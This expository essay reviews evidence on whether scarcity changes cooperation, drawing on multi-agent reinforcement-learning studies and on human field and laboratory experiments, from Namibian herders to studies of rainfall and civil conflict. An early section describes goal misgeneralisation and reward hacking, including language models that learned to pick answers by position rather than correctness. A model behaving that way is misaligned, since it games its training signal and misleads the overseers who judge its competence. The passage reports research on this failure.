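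In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), agents that learned to trade showed a similar gap. Four agents gathered fruit and greens by day, sat around a campfire at night, and earned ten times as much from eating both foods together as from eating one. After long training, they formed pairs and swapped food half a unit at a time. They learned to avoid being cheated by their regular partners, but not always by a third agent.

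Finally, the agent may have been pursuing the wrong goal all along. This can be the hardest failure to foresee, because the agent may still behave correctly in training. All five failures can empty the stock, so you can't tell from the collapse alone which one occurred.

### When the goal was different all along

Machine-learning researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and missed the coin. The reward was correct throughout,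 but in training the agent could earn it equally well by aiming for the coin or for the end of the level.

More varied training reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. By analogy, training agents on a modest range of renewal rates might be enough to teach them to protect a stock rather than to take 2 units. But a coin is visible on the screen, while agents have to infer a renewal rate, so the result may not transfer to a commons.

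*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the condition formally. If the training situations are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in other situations. Plenty creates this ambiguity because an agent rewarded for the group's long-term harvest gets the same reward whether it has learned to protect the stock, follow its neighbours or repeat a number.

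Language models can misgeneralise in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position instead of correctness, even though every training example was factually right. Further training without this bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

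A later paper, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aims to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will follow. The researchers trained agents to seek one object, or first one and then another, then put them in settings with two objects and recorded how often each agent chose each object. For a shared resource, a comparable test would offer an agent a choice between its usual harvest and the survival of the stock, a choice it never faces in plenty.

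### What apple-gathering agents learned

The best-known evidence on scarcity and learned aggression is the apple game of Leibo and colleagues. The researchers varied how long a picked apple took to grow back and how long a player stayed out of the game after two hits from the other's beam. A longer removal makes an attack more valuable because the attacker has the apples to itself for longer. They measured aggression as the rate of beam use while both players were in the game. Scarce apples and long removals both encouraged aggression, and the differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

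The peaceful agents may have been doing little more than ignoring each other, rather than showing restraint. When Leibo and colleagues gave agents larger neural networks, which can learn more complex behaviour, aggression in this game increased. They explain that hitting a moving rival is hard to learn, whereas an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other agent. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together. To coordinate, agents had to learn something about their partner, and larger networks led to more cooperation.

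These aggression results are a level comparison, but a further step came closer to a shift test. The researchers labelled policies from the plentiful, short-removal settings "cooperators" and policies from the scarce, long-removal settings "defectors". They then matched these policies in every combination across the whole range of conditions, so policies trained in plenty also played in scarcity.

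But the researchers used these matches to calculate payoffs. Most of the games that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which two plenty-trained agents earned more than two scarcity-trained agents, but either player could gain by being the aggressive type. The published results include rewards but not beam use, so we can't tell whether the plenty-trained agents stayed peaceful when apples were scarce.

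In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents could create their own scarcity. Twelve agents gathered apples, which grew back faster when other apples were nearby. An empty spot had a 10 per cent chance per step of regrowing an apple if more than four others were nearby, 1 per cent if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none.

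In the first of three phases, the agents wandered at random, and apples stayed plentiful because the agents were bad at harvesting them. The agents found no benefit in using their beams and soon stopped, so an observer would have seen a peaceful group with plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random.

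From about episode 1,500, the agents learned that when apples were very scarce, they gained by hitting a rival with the beam and taking the apples it would have eaten. They then began to attack even when apples were more and more plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because each hit removed an agent from the game for 25 steps, leaving fewer agents harvesting at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. The agents with the beam would therefore have scored lower on peace but higher on sustainability than those without it.

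Here the same agents experienced a fall in resources, so the experiment tells us more about the effects of change than a comparison between fixed resource levels would. But they caused the fall themselves and kept learning during it, so it doesn't show how agents with fixed parameters would react. Aggression may have spread from scarcity into plenty because it increased the agents' rewards, rather than out of habit. In a version where only some agents could attack, Perolat and colleagues found that late in training the attackers earned more reward than the others, whatever the proportion of attackers.

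The direct test would be to train cooperating agents in plenty, freeze them and measure how they treat one another in scarcity. Very few published studies come close to this. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) varied the growth rate and capacity of a shared resource after training, but the trained agent was a planner that allocated the resource among others. The researchers extracted an explicit allocation rule that performed steadily as capacity changed, while the original planner's results fluctuated more. Such a planner has no incentive to take the resource for itself, so its stability is little evidence about cooperation.

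*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for testing trained agents, includes an orchard that two players must defend together without over-harvesting it. Its test scenarios place agents with unfamiliar partners, such as peaceful ones that harvest too much. These scenarios test whether agents keep cooperating when their partners change, as may happen in a shortage, but not whether they keep cooperating when resources run short.

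### Does cooperation learned in one game transfer to others?

People can carry cooperative habits into settings that don't reward them. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had volunteers play repeated games under rules that either did or didn't support cooperation, then one-off games in which generosity brought no return. Volunteers who had played under the cooperative rules were more generous, and the effect was concentrated among those who relied more on intuition. The incentive to cooperate changed between the two stages, but the supply of resources didn't, so a habit that survives this change might still fail when giving costs more.

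In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried to teach such a disposition directly to a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, by training it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. Another earned the sum of both players' points. The researchers then tested both versions on four other games, with new names for the moves and a partner that played at random.

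The version trained on the norm almost never broke it in any of the games. The version trained on joint points cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where the players could get the best joint result only by defecting. In training, mutual cooperation had always produced the most joint points, so the reward was the same whether the model learned to maximise the joint result or to always cooperate. Tennant and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that the model may have been unable to take its partner's last move into account. The version trained on joint points broke the norm as rarely as the other version, so a test of the norm alone would have rated the two equally.

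Part of what the models learned was also tied to particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two move names used in training, the models could not adjust. When unrelated prompts contained those names, the models' choices tended to follow a pattern similar to the one learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too alike to prove that the models had learned anything general. *Pedagogical Games* partly answers this objection. It trained models only on numerical games with no moral language, then measured harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments, where they fell by up to 35 per cent. The benefit appeared only after training on repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited the model's ability, and not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The tests covered more complex strategy, more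 capable models and more natural settings, but did not cover a shrinking shared resource.

Rewarding agents for a shared result can also improve teamwork without making them more trusting elsewhere. During training in *Avalon-M1*, the share of team runs in which an agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 to nearly 60 per cent. The model also played a stag hunt, in which at least six of eight players had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed and anyone could take a smaller, guaranteed payoff instead. Over the same training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent.

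In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but not self-interest. They had learned to help teammates they could count on and had grown more cautious about the rest. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on individual rewards, so the shared reward may not have caused the caution.

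## How people treat each other when resources run short

Researchers have compared communities that have long had different amounts of resources, visited farmers before and after harvest, and cut the supply in games played for money. They use these methods because they can't stop people from learning and then test them in a shortage, as they can with a trained agent. The results disagree even on whether scarcity makes people treat each other better or worse.

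### Spite and cooperation among Namibian herders

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, ran two games with 120 people from herding communities in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in a season, and half where it produced less than 100. All were Nama, and most lived mainly off livestock grazed on communal land.

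One game measured spite. Two anonymous players received 10 Namibian dollars each, about a quarter of a day's wage, and each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money. Destroying money earned a player nothing, and it couldn't prevent or deter an attack because both players chose at the same time and played only once. The other game was a public goods game in which three players had 10 dollars each and could contribute to a shared pool. Each dollar contributed paid 50 cents to every player, so the contributor lost 50 cents and the other two gained 50 cents each.

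| | Scarce grazing | Better grazing |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the partner's money | 40% | 23% |
| Destroyed it, among players who expected the partner to do so | 93% | 69% |
| Destroyed it, among players who did not expect this | 22% | 7% |
| Average contribution to the pool | 4.73 dollars | 4.45 dollars |

Spite was nearly twice as common where grazing was scarce (24 of 60 people) as in the other area (14 of 60), but people in the two areas cooperated about equally. With so few people, the size of the gap in spite is uncertain, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to about 33 percentage points. The sample could also be too small to detect a modest difference in cooperation.

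Judging by the percentages in the table, about a quarter of the players in each area expected an attack, so more widespread fear doesn't seem to explain the gap. The areas differed in how often players destroyed money, both among those who expected an attack and among those who didn't. However, players stated their expectations after choosing whether to destroy money, so some may have claimed to expect an attack to justify their own.

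Of the 38 people who spitefully destroyed money, 37 also contributed to the pool. On average they gave 51 per cent of their money, compared with 43 per cent for everyone else, though this difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for other factors. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, but worry about falling behind when nobody can. A study that measured only contributions would have found that scarcity made no difference to how these herders treated each other.

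Players also contributed less to the public goods game when they had just played the destruction game, averaging 3.86 dollars compared with 5.30 dollars when the public goods game came first. That difference is about five times as large as the one between the two areas.

*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews other experiments with the destruction game. In one, Syrian refugees were similarly more likely to destroy other people's money if they lived in camp districts with fewer facilities. The paper also cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, in which people destroyed money about 30 per cent of the time when they could, so some spite is normal even without scarcity. Spite also depends heavily on how the act is presented. When one team described it as damage to the group's common property, almost nobody did it.

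### What the soil can and can't settle

Comparing rich and poor pastures usually can't show whether scarcity causes spite or spite causes scarcity, because herders who can't get along may overgraze their land. In this part of Namibia, however, the pastures differ mainly because of their soil. Rocky ground in the west lets water sink in and helps plants grow, while the soil further east is less favourable. Herds are also larger on the better land, and we would expect the opposite if overgrazing had caused the difference.

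The greater spite on the worse land probably didn't arise because spiteful people moved there or cooperative people left. Newcomers need permission from traditional authorities or local water associations, and none of the places in the study had seen migration in the previous ten years. Population density was almost the same in both areas, so less grass per hectare also meant less per person.

This still compares areas with different levels of scarcity, because nobody's pasture changed. The soil argument makes it unlikely that spite caused the scarcity, but the two areas may differ in other ways that affect behaviour. For example, 67 per cent of livestock owners in the better area kept cattle, compared with about 12 per cent in the other. Testing more people from the same two areas wouldn't solve this, but testing many pairs of areas would help.

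The study also doesn't show how people on the better land would treat each other if their grass failed. The journal version, *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014), therefore describes the finding as an effect of long-term exposure to scarcity.

Other studies comparing levels of scarcity have found effects on cooperation itself, in both directions. Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015), in *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, ran a game in Ethiopia about cutting trees in a communal forest. Players who faced scarcity cooperated less than those who had more trees. But *Resource Scarcity Can Help Improve Local Cooperation* links long-term water scarcity to better-managed irrigation and a stronger norm of cooperation among villagers. One possible reason for the difference is that the villagers had years to work out rules, whereas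 players in a game have only a few rounds.

### When the supply changes during the game

Studies of shared resources can appear to contradict each other because "taking less" can mean taking a smaller amount or a smaller share. If a shared water supply falls from 100 units to 20 and a player's take falls from 50 to 15, the player takes less water, but their share rises from 50% to 75%.

Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2007), in *Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons*, found that players took less when they began with a scarce resource that could die out, but still too much to save it. Players who began with abundance were more likely to take the maximum. Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015) explain, in their review of such work in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*, that different groups began with different amounts, so this study too compared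 groups at different levels of scarcity.

Pfaff and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rutte and Wilke, in which people took less under scarcity. They adjusted more when the shortage came from outside the group than when group members had caused it.

Blanco, Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas addressed this question more directly by changing the stock within groups of Colombian water users. According to Pfaff and colleagues, users gradually cut their take when the stock fell to a moderate level, but immediately took more when it fell to the point of full depletion. Without knowing how much they could take while sustaining the reduced stock, we can't tell whether that increase was a failure of cooperation.

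*Does Scarcity Exacerbate the Tragedy of the Commons?* reports another experiment, in which fishers took more than the Nash equilibrium when the stock was low. At that equilibrium, no player can earn more by changing only their own catch. Players who take more reduce their own earnings as well as everyone else's, so selfishness alone can't explain what the fishers did. They may have misjudged the game or panicked, or some may have cared more about beating the others than about their own earnings.

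Pfaff and colleagues tested whether past scarcity changes how people act later. They placed 320 people from a farming area in south-west Colombia in groups of five along an imaginary canal. In each of 12 rounds, the first player took as much water as they liked and left the rest to the players downstream, who chose in turn. Each unit was worth 100 pesos. Half of the participants had 20 units per round, then 60, then 100, with four rounds at each level. The others had the same amounts in reverse order. Every participant went through both scarcity and relative plenty, so this was a shift test.

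When there was more water, players upstream took more units but a smaller share. Those who had started with scarcity took a larger share of the bigger supplies than those who had started with plenty. When water was scarce, at 20 units, average takes looked similar whether scarcity came first or last. Eight rounds with more water therefore seem to have made little difference to how people later handled scarcity, but scarcity did affect how they later handled plenty.

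The researchers suggest that people who leave little for others may justify it to themselves by caring less about them. A rival theory predicts the opposite, that people used to having little will be satisfied sooner and leave more. The results fit the first idea better, but the experiment didn't measure what players thought of each other. It also didn't test true plenty, because players still competed for water even when there were 100 units. The water didn't replenish either, so a unit that one player left was worth exactly as much to another. The game therefore measured generosity, but not the restraint needed to sustain a shared resource.

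Scarcity can change how people cooperate, as it did in a water-sharing game in Tanzania also described by Pfaff and colleagues. Players needed a minimum amount of water to produce anything, so dividing a small supply equally could waste it. When water was scarce, upstream players took more on average, but they were also more likely to rotate who received enough to produce. Equal sharing was still the most common choice.

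Whether a shared resource lasts can depend as much on the people using it as on the resource itself. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* describes a laboratory game in which researchers measured how willing each player was to follow a costly rule, then varied how fast the resource grew back. Groups sustained the resource only when it grew back fast and they had enough rule-followers.

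### Before and after the harvest

Many farming communities run short every year just before harvest, so researchers can compare how the same community behaves in scarcity and in plenty. Civai and colleagues describe three such studies. In Afghanistan, farmers were less likely to punish someone for dividing money unfairly in the lean season than after the harvest. Thai rice farmers favoured their own group over outsiders less before the harvest than after it, and Guatemalan coffee farmers showed less of this favouritism before the harvest than during it.

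Civai and colleagues interpret these results as signs of leniency and mutual support in hard times, but other explanations are possible. If punishing costs money, a farmer who is short of it may be unable to afford to punish, and people who divide things unfairly will then go unpunished. Favouritism, the gap between how people treat insiders and outsiders, can shrink because people become kinder to outsiders or because they become less kind to their own group.

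In a study in rural Tanzania, however, people invested less during the lean season in a game where investing benefited the players jointly but put the investor's own money at risk. This fits the survival models described earlier, in which trusting someone becomes dangerous for a person who has little left.

These studies come closer to shift tests than the Namibian study does. But the farmers have been through many lean seasons and know when the next harvest is due. Their behaviour shows how people handle a familiar shortage, and they may act differently in one they have never experienced.

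Cooperation may also depend on whether everyone loses at once. *Climate change collective shocks and intra community cooperation* (2025) suggests that shocks to individuals increase cooperation because people share risks, while shocks to the whole community reduce it. The insurance model in the second section predicts the same pattern. The researchers also found more cooperation among pastoralists than among farmers, and suggest that pastoralists' greater past exposure to collective risks may be one reason.

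### Famine and recovery among the Ik

The Ik, who live in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, became a famous example of scarcity destroying generosity. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull did fieldwork there between 1964 and 1967 and described them in *The Mountain People* (1972) as "unfriendly", "uncharitable" and "mean". He reported that parents abandoned children, and argued that selfishness had become part of Ik culture as an adaptation to scarcity.

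Later visitors described the Ik very differently from Turnbull. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked among them in 1983, listed many errors in Turnbull's account and wrote that he sometimes felt these were "an entirely different people". Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, report that households regularly share food, water, clothing and money. Ik people also told them that they customarily share more in the dry "hunger season". One man explained that people who keep their grain to themselves will still run out, and then nobody will help them.

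Townsend and colleagues also ran a dictator game with 120 Ik adults, in which one player divides roughly a day's wage with an anonymous person who has no say in the split. In the basic version, the Ik gave away 23 per cent on average, compared with an average of 35 per cent across 17 comparable studies. Their result was within the 19 to 52 per cent that the researchers calculated could be expected from a new study. The Ik gave more in a version that described the recipient as needy and first asked players about spirits believed to punish people who don't share.

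Townsend and colleagues conclude that Turnbull saw the effects of a severe famine in 1965 and 1966, when people were too exhausted to cooperate, rather than the effects of Ik culture. The famine took away their capability to help each other, but the disposition survived or came back. The researchers say that generosity re-emerged within 50 years. Heine's visit, 17 years after that famine and only two years after another, suggests that it may have taken far less time.

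This evidence is much weaker than evidence from a shift test. Nobody measured sharing among the Ik before, during and after the famine, and the dictator games took place half a century later. Because Turnbull's account also contained errors, we can't tell how much generosity the famine destroyed and how much Turnbull missed. The case does show that it is risky to infer a lasting disposition from behaviour in an emergency.

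### Short-lived hunger and cheating

Ordinary hunger has much smaller effects. In four studies with 795 participants, psychologists compared how hungry and well-fed people treated others. In two laboratory experiments, everyone fasted overnight and only half received food before the tasks. In another study, they recruited people outside a cafeteria before or after lunch.

The researchers combined the results using d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. When the other person couldn't affect the outcome, as in the dictator game, hunger reduced generosity very slightly (d = 0.108). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen well-fed person would be more generous than a randomly chosen hungry person about 53 per cent of the time. When outcomes depended on both sides, as in public goods games, hungry people were if anything slightly more cooperative, but the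 difference was not statistically significant (d = −0.076).

Hunger made little difference even when people were dividing food. Of ten packs of nuts, people gave away an average of 5.2 before lunch and 5.4 after it. In another study, most people expected hunger to make others more selfish, which was wrong at least for hunger this mild.

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose at random who stayed hungry, so the two groups had similar backgrounds. Comparing them therefore estimates how a sudden shortage affects people who usually have enough, although nobody took part in both conditions. But people who miss breakfast know they can eat within hours, so the results provide little evidence about famine.

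Short-lived scarcity seems to make people cheat more. *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies with 6,921 participants. Dishonest behaviour for gain rose by 0.24 standard deviations when people were short of money, 0.32 when experimenters reminded them of scarcity, and 0.39 when they were hungry or thirsty. Low social class, the researchers' measure of lasting scarcity, had almost no effect (0.02).

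The studies of sudden and lasting shortages differ in more than duration, because experimenters can create a brief shortage but can't assign people a social class. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that sudden shortages make people behave badly and lasting ones don't, and spite was in fact more common among the Namibian herders with lasting scarcity. There is no reason to expect cheating and spite to follow the same pattern, since cheating makes a person richer and spite makes them poorer.

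Five experiments in the meta-analysis may explain why hunger increases cheating but hardly affects generosity. In these experiments, hungry or thirsty people were more likely to act dishonestly to get what they lacked, but less likely to do so for other things. A hungry person may therefore cheat to get a snack while remaining just as generous towards a stranger.

### Poor surroundings without a personal shortage

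In *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* (2026), Vogel, Priestley and colleagues report that people seem more willing to help others when opportunities are scarce. In three studies, 510 people watched a film that was occasionally interrupted by offers. They could click rapidly or squeeze a handgrip for a chance to earn a reward, either for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. Most offers in the "poor" parts of the experiment were small and unlikely to pay out, while most in the "rich" parts were large and likely to pay out.

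Each participant experienced both settings. They were more willing to accept an offer of the same value in the poor setting, and the difference was greater when the reward went to the stranger. Vogel and colleagues explain this with a theory from animal foraging, in which a bird that can ignore small prey when large prey is common should eat it when large prey is rare. People may similarly be less choosy about opportunities to help when good ones are rare.

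However, the poor setting didn't reduce what the participants themselves had. Strangers earned more in the rich setting because the offers there were better. In the University of Birmingham's *People are more helpful when in poor environments*, one of the researchers relates the result to the debate about whether people with lower incomes are more generous. The experiment doesn't address that debate directly, because it varied the available opportunities, not people's wealth. It is even weaker evidence about whether people would share food or water if they were running out themselves.

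### Why the results differ

To explain the mixed results, Civai and colleagues argue that scarcity draws people's attention to what they lack and takes up mental capacity, so they rely more on habits, emotions and what others expect of them. Whether they then become more helpful depends partly on whether helping would bring back what is missing. During a COVID-19 lockdown, for example, people who mainly missed company became more cooperative in a public goods game, while those who mainly missed their freedom became less so. The researchers reason that cooperating could restore company but not freedom.

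The experiments in which hungry people cheated specifically for food fit well with the idea that scarcity encourages antisocial acts when people can use them to get what they lack. The Namibian study doesn't fit, although Civai and colleagues cite it as support. The herders who destroyed money had to pay to do so and gained nothing, except that they might end up ahead of their partner.

The researchers also argue that scarcity encourages kindness in close-knit communities with shared expectations, and they use this to explain the behavior of the Thai and Guatemalan farmers. But among the Namibian herders, who shared a language, a religion and a way of life, scarcity was associated with more spite and no clear increase in cooperation. There are so many possible influences that researchers can easily find one that fits a result after the fact, so to test an explanation fairly, they have to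 choose the influence beforehand and vary it.

In *Scarcity and Cooperation*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) varied both scarcity and expectations about other people. They gave 60 students a task in which half always had about one token left and the other half had about ten. The students needed to keep at least one token to earn a small reward. Between rounds, the students played a public goods game with three other players, whose choices the researchers controlled. In one block, 70 per cent of these players contributed, and in the other, 30 per cent did.

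In one experiment, when most others contributed, students who were short of tokens contributed 58 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those with plenty. When few others contributed, both groups contributed about 22 per cent of the time. Contributing could not win back any tokens, so needing more tokens can't explain the difference. Scarcity seems to have made students follow a cooperative majority more closely. However, the shortage was trivial, and no student went from plenty to scarcity during the experiment.

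Suri and Börner found that losing income led players in a game about harvesting a shared forest to cut more trees, unless the researchers had activated a social norm about harvesting.

However, expectations can't explain everything. In Namibia, spite was three times as common in the scarce area even among players who expected no attack. If scarcity only made people respond more strongly to what they expect from others, it should have increased spite only among players who expected an attack.

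## Does scarcity cause violent conflict?

Games played for money can reveal spite, but they can't show whether a shortage leads people to kill one another. To find out, researchers study records of riots, cattle raids and civil wars. They have disagreed for three decades about what those records show, partly because they ask different questions. Some trace how a particular shortage led to a war, while others estimate how much more likely violence becomes when there is too little rain.

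### Tracing the path from shortage to war

In the 1990s the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon led a group in Toronto that gave the best-known account of how scarcity leads to violence. The group's definition of scarcity included unequal distribution, which the scarcity ratio leaves out, as well as falling supply and rising demand.

Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon (2000), in *The Environment and Violent Conflict*, describe two patterns the group found. In "resource capture", powerful people take control of a resource as it dwindles and the population grows. In "ecological marginalization", people without access to good land move to steep hillsides or other fragile places and damage them. Both patterns can lead to violence indirectly, when scarcity makes people poorer, drives them to migrate or weakens the state.

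The Senegal River valley, one of Homer-Dixon's cases, shows how hard such paths can be to classify. Drought and fears of food shortages in the 1970s led governments in the region to plan dams, and the prospect of irrigation sharply raised the value of land along the river. Mauritania's Moorish elite then rewrote the law to strip black farmers and herders of their rights to that land. In 1989, killings in the valley set off ethnic violence in Mauritania and Senegal in which several hundred people died, and Mauritania expelled about 70,000 black citizens. Homer-Dixon counts this as resource capture. But the elite took the land when it was about to become more productive, so the case also fits the view that people fight when there is more to win.

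Gleditsch (1998), in *Armed Conflict and the Environment*, listed nine faults in research of this kind, including neglecting politics and economics, reversing cause and effect, and choosing cases by their outcome. To see why the choice of cases matters, suppose that 50 of 100 countries are short of farmland, and that 10 of those 50 have civil wars, as do 10 of the other 50. The risk of civil war is 20 per cent in both groups, so scarcity makes no difference. But a researcher who studies only the ten countries with both scarcity and war will find a shortage before every war.

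Schwartz and colleagues reply that the group chose such cases on purpose. They distinguish a causal effect, how much more likely war becomes, from a causal mechanism, the steps that lead to it. Case studies can reveal the steps, and the group never claimed to measure the effect. In their view, scarcity can be a necessary part of a combination that is enough to cause war, such as drought together with discrimination and a government that can't respond, but other combinations cause war without scarcity.

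This is a fair defence of case studies for finding mechanisms. But someone who starts from a war and works backwards can't tell how often the same steps end in peace.

### Comparing a place with itself

To estimate the size of the effect, researchers also need shortages that did not lead to war. Comparing dry countries with wet ones won't do, because countries differ in much else that affects the risk of war. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, give the example of Norway and Nigeria. They accept only studies that compare each place with itself over time, usually with a model of this form:

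conflict(i, t) = β × climate(i, t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i, t).

Here i is the place and t is the year. The constant μ(i) accounts for lasting differences between places, such as their histories, and θ(t) accounts for whatever affects all places in the same year. The researchers want to know β, the change in conflict when the climate variable rises by one unit. ε is whatever remains unexplained.

Studies of weather and conflict come closer to a shift test than other research on war, because weather changes the resources available to the same population. But like the harvest studies, they mainly capture how people respond to a familiar kind of bad year rather than to a lasting decline.

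Weather also helps researchers tell whether a slump causes a war or results from it. Wars ruin economies, and people may stop investing when they see a war coming, so the conflict may cause even a slump that comes before it. But a war doesn't change the rainfall. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, therefore used rainfall to study how economic growth affected civil conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. In the median African country, farmers irrigate only 1 per cent of the cropland, so a change in rainfall affects the whole economy.

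The method has two steps. *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel and Satyanath, 2011) reproduces the figures for them from the original data. When rainfall was 20 per cent higher than the year before, growth was about 1 percentage point higher, and the chance of conflict a year later was about 2.4 points lower. If rain affects conflict only through growth, each point of growth lowers the risk by about 2.5 points, and a 5-point fall in growth raises it by more than 12 points. That is a large increase compared with the average risk of 27 per cent.

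By the same arithmetic, even a year with no rain would cut that year's growth by slightly less than 5 points, so the headline figure describes a much bigger economic shock than an ordinary drought would cause.

### Rain that falls and rain that is low

Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to measuring a shock by how much rainfall had changed since the previous year. Suppose a country gets 1,000 millimetres of rain one year, 1,300 the next, and 1,000 again in the third. By this measure, the third year has a 23 per cent drop in rainfall, even though there was no drought.

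Ciccone entered each year's rainfall separately instead. If drought causes conflict, low rainfall should raise the risk a year later, but he found no significant sign of this. The original result came from a higher risk of conflict two years after unusually wet years, which no obvious theory predicts. When he extended the data to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict. Ciccone later showed that methods not designed for temporary shocks can make a drop in income seem to raise the risk of conflict when it actually lowers it.

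Miguel and Satyanath replied that their conclusion about growth still holds when they use rainfall levels, though only just (p = 0.053). They also found less conflict when the previous year was wetter (a coefficient of −0.115) and more when the year before that was wetter (+0.110). We would expect coefficients of nearly equal size and opposite sign if people react to a drop in rainfall, and behavioural economists have found that people often react strongly to losses relative to what they had. But each coefficient has a standard error of almost 0.08, so neither is clearly different from zero. We can't tell from these data whether people fight because rainfall has dropped, because it is low, or for some reason to do with the earlier wet year.

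Both sides agree that the national data are fragile. After 1999, rainfall no longer predicts economic growth in these countries, so it can't serve as a stand-in for economic shocks. Miguel and Satyanath also report that new releases of the conflict and rainfall data correlate at only 0.85 and 0.89 with the versions they first used. They think these differences matter more than the choice between rainfall levels and rainfall changes. Both they and Ciccone recommend more local data.

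### Does rain affect conflict only through income?

The two-step method fails if rain also affects violence in some other way. *Rainfall and conflict* (Sarsons, 2015) tested this with religious riots in India. Some districts lie downstream of irrigation dams, which protect their farmers from poor rains. According to the World Bank's *Economy, conflict, and rain revisited*, which describes an earlier version of the research, rain raised farm wages in the unprotected districts, and riots there were less common in rainy periods. In the protected districts, rain had no effect on wages, yet riots were still less common when it rained.

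A simple explanation is that rain keeps people at home, which makes it hard to gather a crowd. But riots might also spread from unprotected districts to protected ones, which would produce the same pattern even if rain affected riots only through wages. Sarsons also studied riots in the same period as the rain, whereas much of the African result concerns conflict a year later, when the rain can no longer be keeping people at home.

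Evidence from Indonesia supports the income explanation. *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?* (Gatti, Baylis and Crost, 2020) found that low rainfall in the growing season reduced harvests and increased conflict, and that irrigation weakened the link. *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict* (Vanden Eynde and Vargas, 2025) describes a similar test in Africa by Harari and La Ferrara, which found that droughts led to conflict only when they came at a time of year that damaged the local crops. This timing shouldn't matter if drought increases violence mainly by keeping roads dry.

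Poor harvests therefore seem to be one way drought leads to violence, but not the only one. Their importance probably differs between riots in Indian cities and rebellions in the countryside.

### The dispute over the average effect

Hsiang and colleagues combined 60 studies that compared each place with itself over time, or that they could reanalyse in this way. They measured changes in climate in standard deviations, so one unit is a typical swing for that place. By their median estimates, each unit of change towards higher temperatures or more extreme rainfall increased the frequency of violence between individuals by 4 per cent and of conflict between groups by 14 per cent.

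Climate is an imperfect measure of scarcity. Extreme rainfall includes floods, and heat may make people aggressive even when they lack nothing. Vanden Eynde and Vargas cite research showing that American baseball players retaliate more violently in hot weather. Hsiang and colleagues found that temperature generally had a larger effect than rainfall. Heat also damages crops, so part of its effect may come from shortages, but we can't tell how much from the average.

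In *Climate strongly affects human conflict* (2013), Hsiang acknowledged that his team had measured the size of the effect without knowing the mechanism. He compared the field to medicine in the 1930s, when researchers could show that smoking caused lung cancer but not how. Schwartz and colleagues had used the same example to argue for studying mechanisms. Homer-Dixon's group had described mechanisms but did not know how large the effect was.

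A group of 26 researchers, including Gleditsch and Ciccone, disputed the size as well. In *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014), they objected that the synthesis treated overlapping studies as independent. Of its 22 studies of modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, and more than half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa after 1980.

Overlap matters because it makes an average look more precise than it is. If n equally precise studies have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average is

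(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

times that of a single study. For ten independent studies this is 0.1. Buhaug and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.6 in one case, and if every pair were that similar, the figure would be 0.64. Ten such studies would tell us little more than one and a half independent ones.

They also doubted that land seizures, urban riots and civil wars respond to climate in the same way, and argued that the choice of studies favoured strong results. For example, the synthesis used the 2004 paper by Miguel and colleagues for the country-level link between rain and civil conflict, but left out Ciccone's reanalysis.

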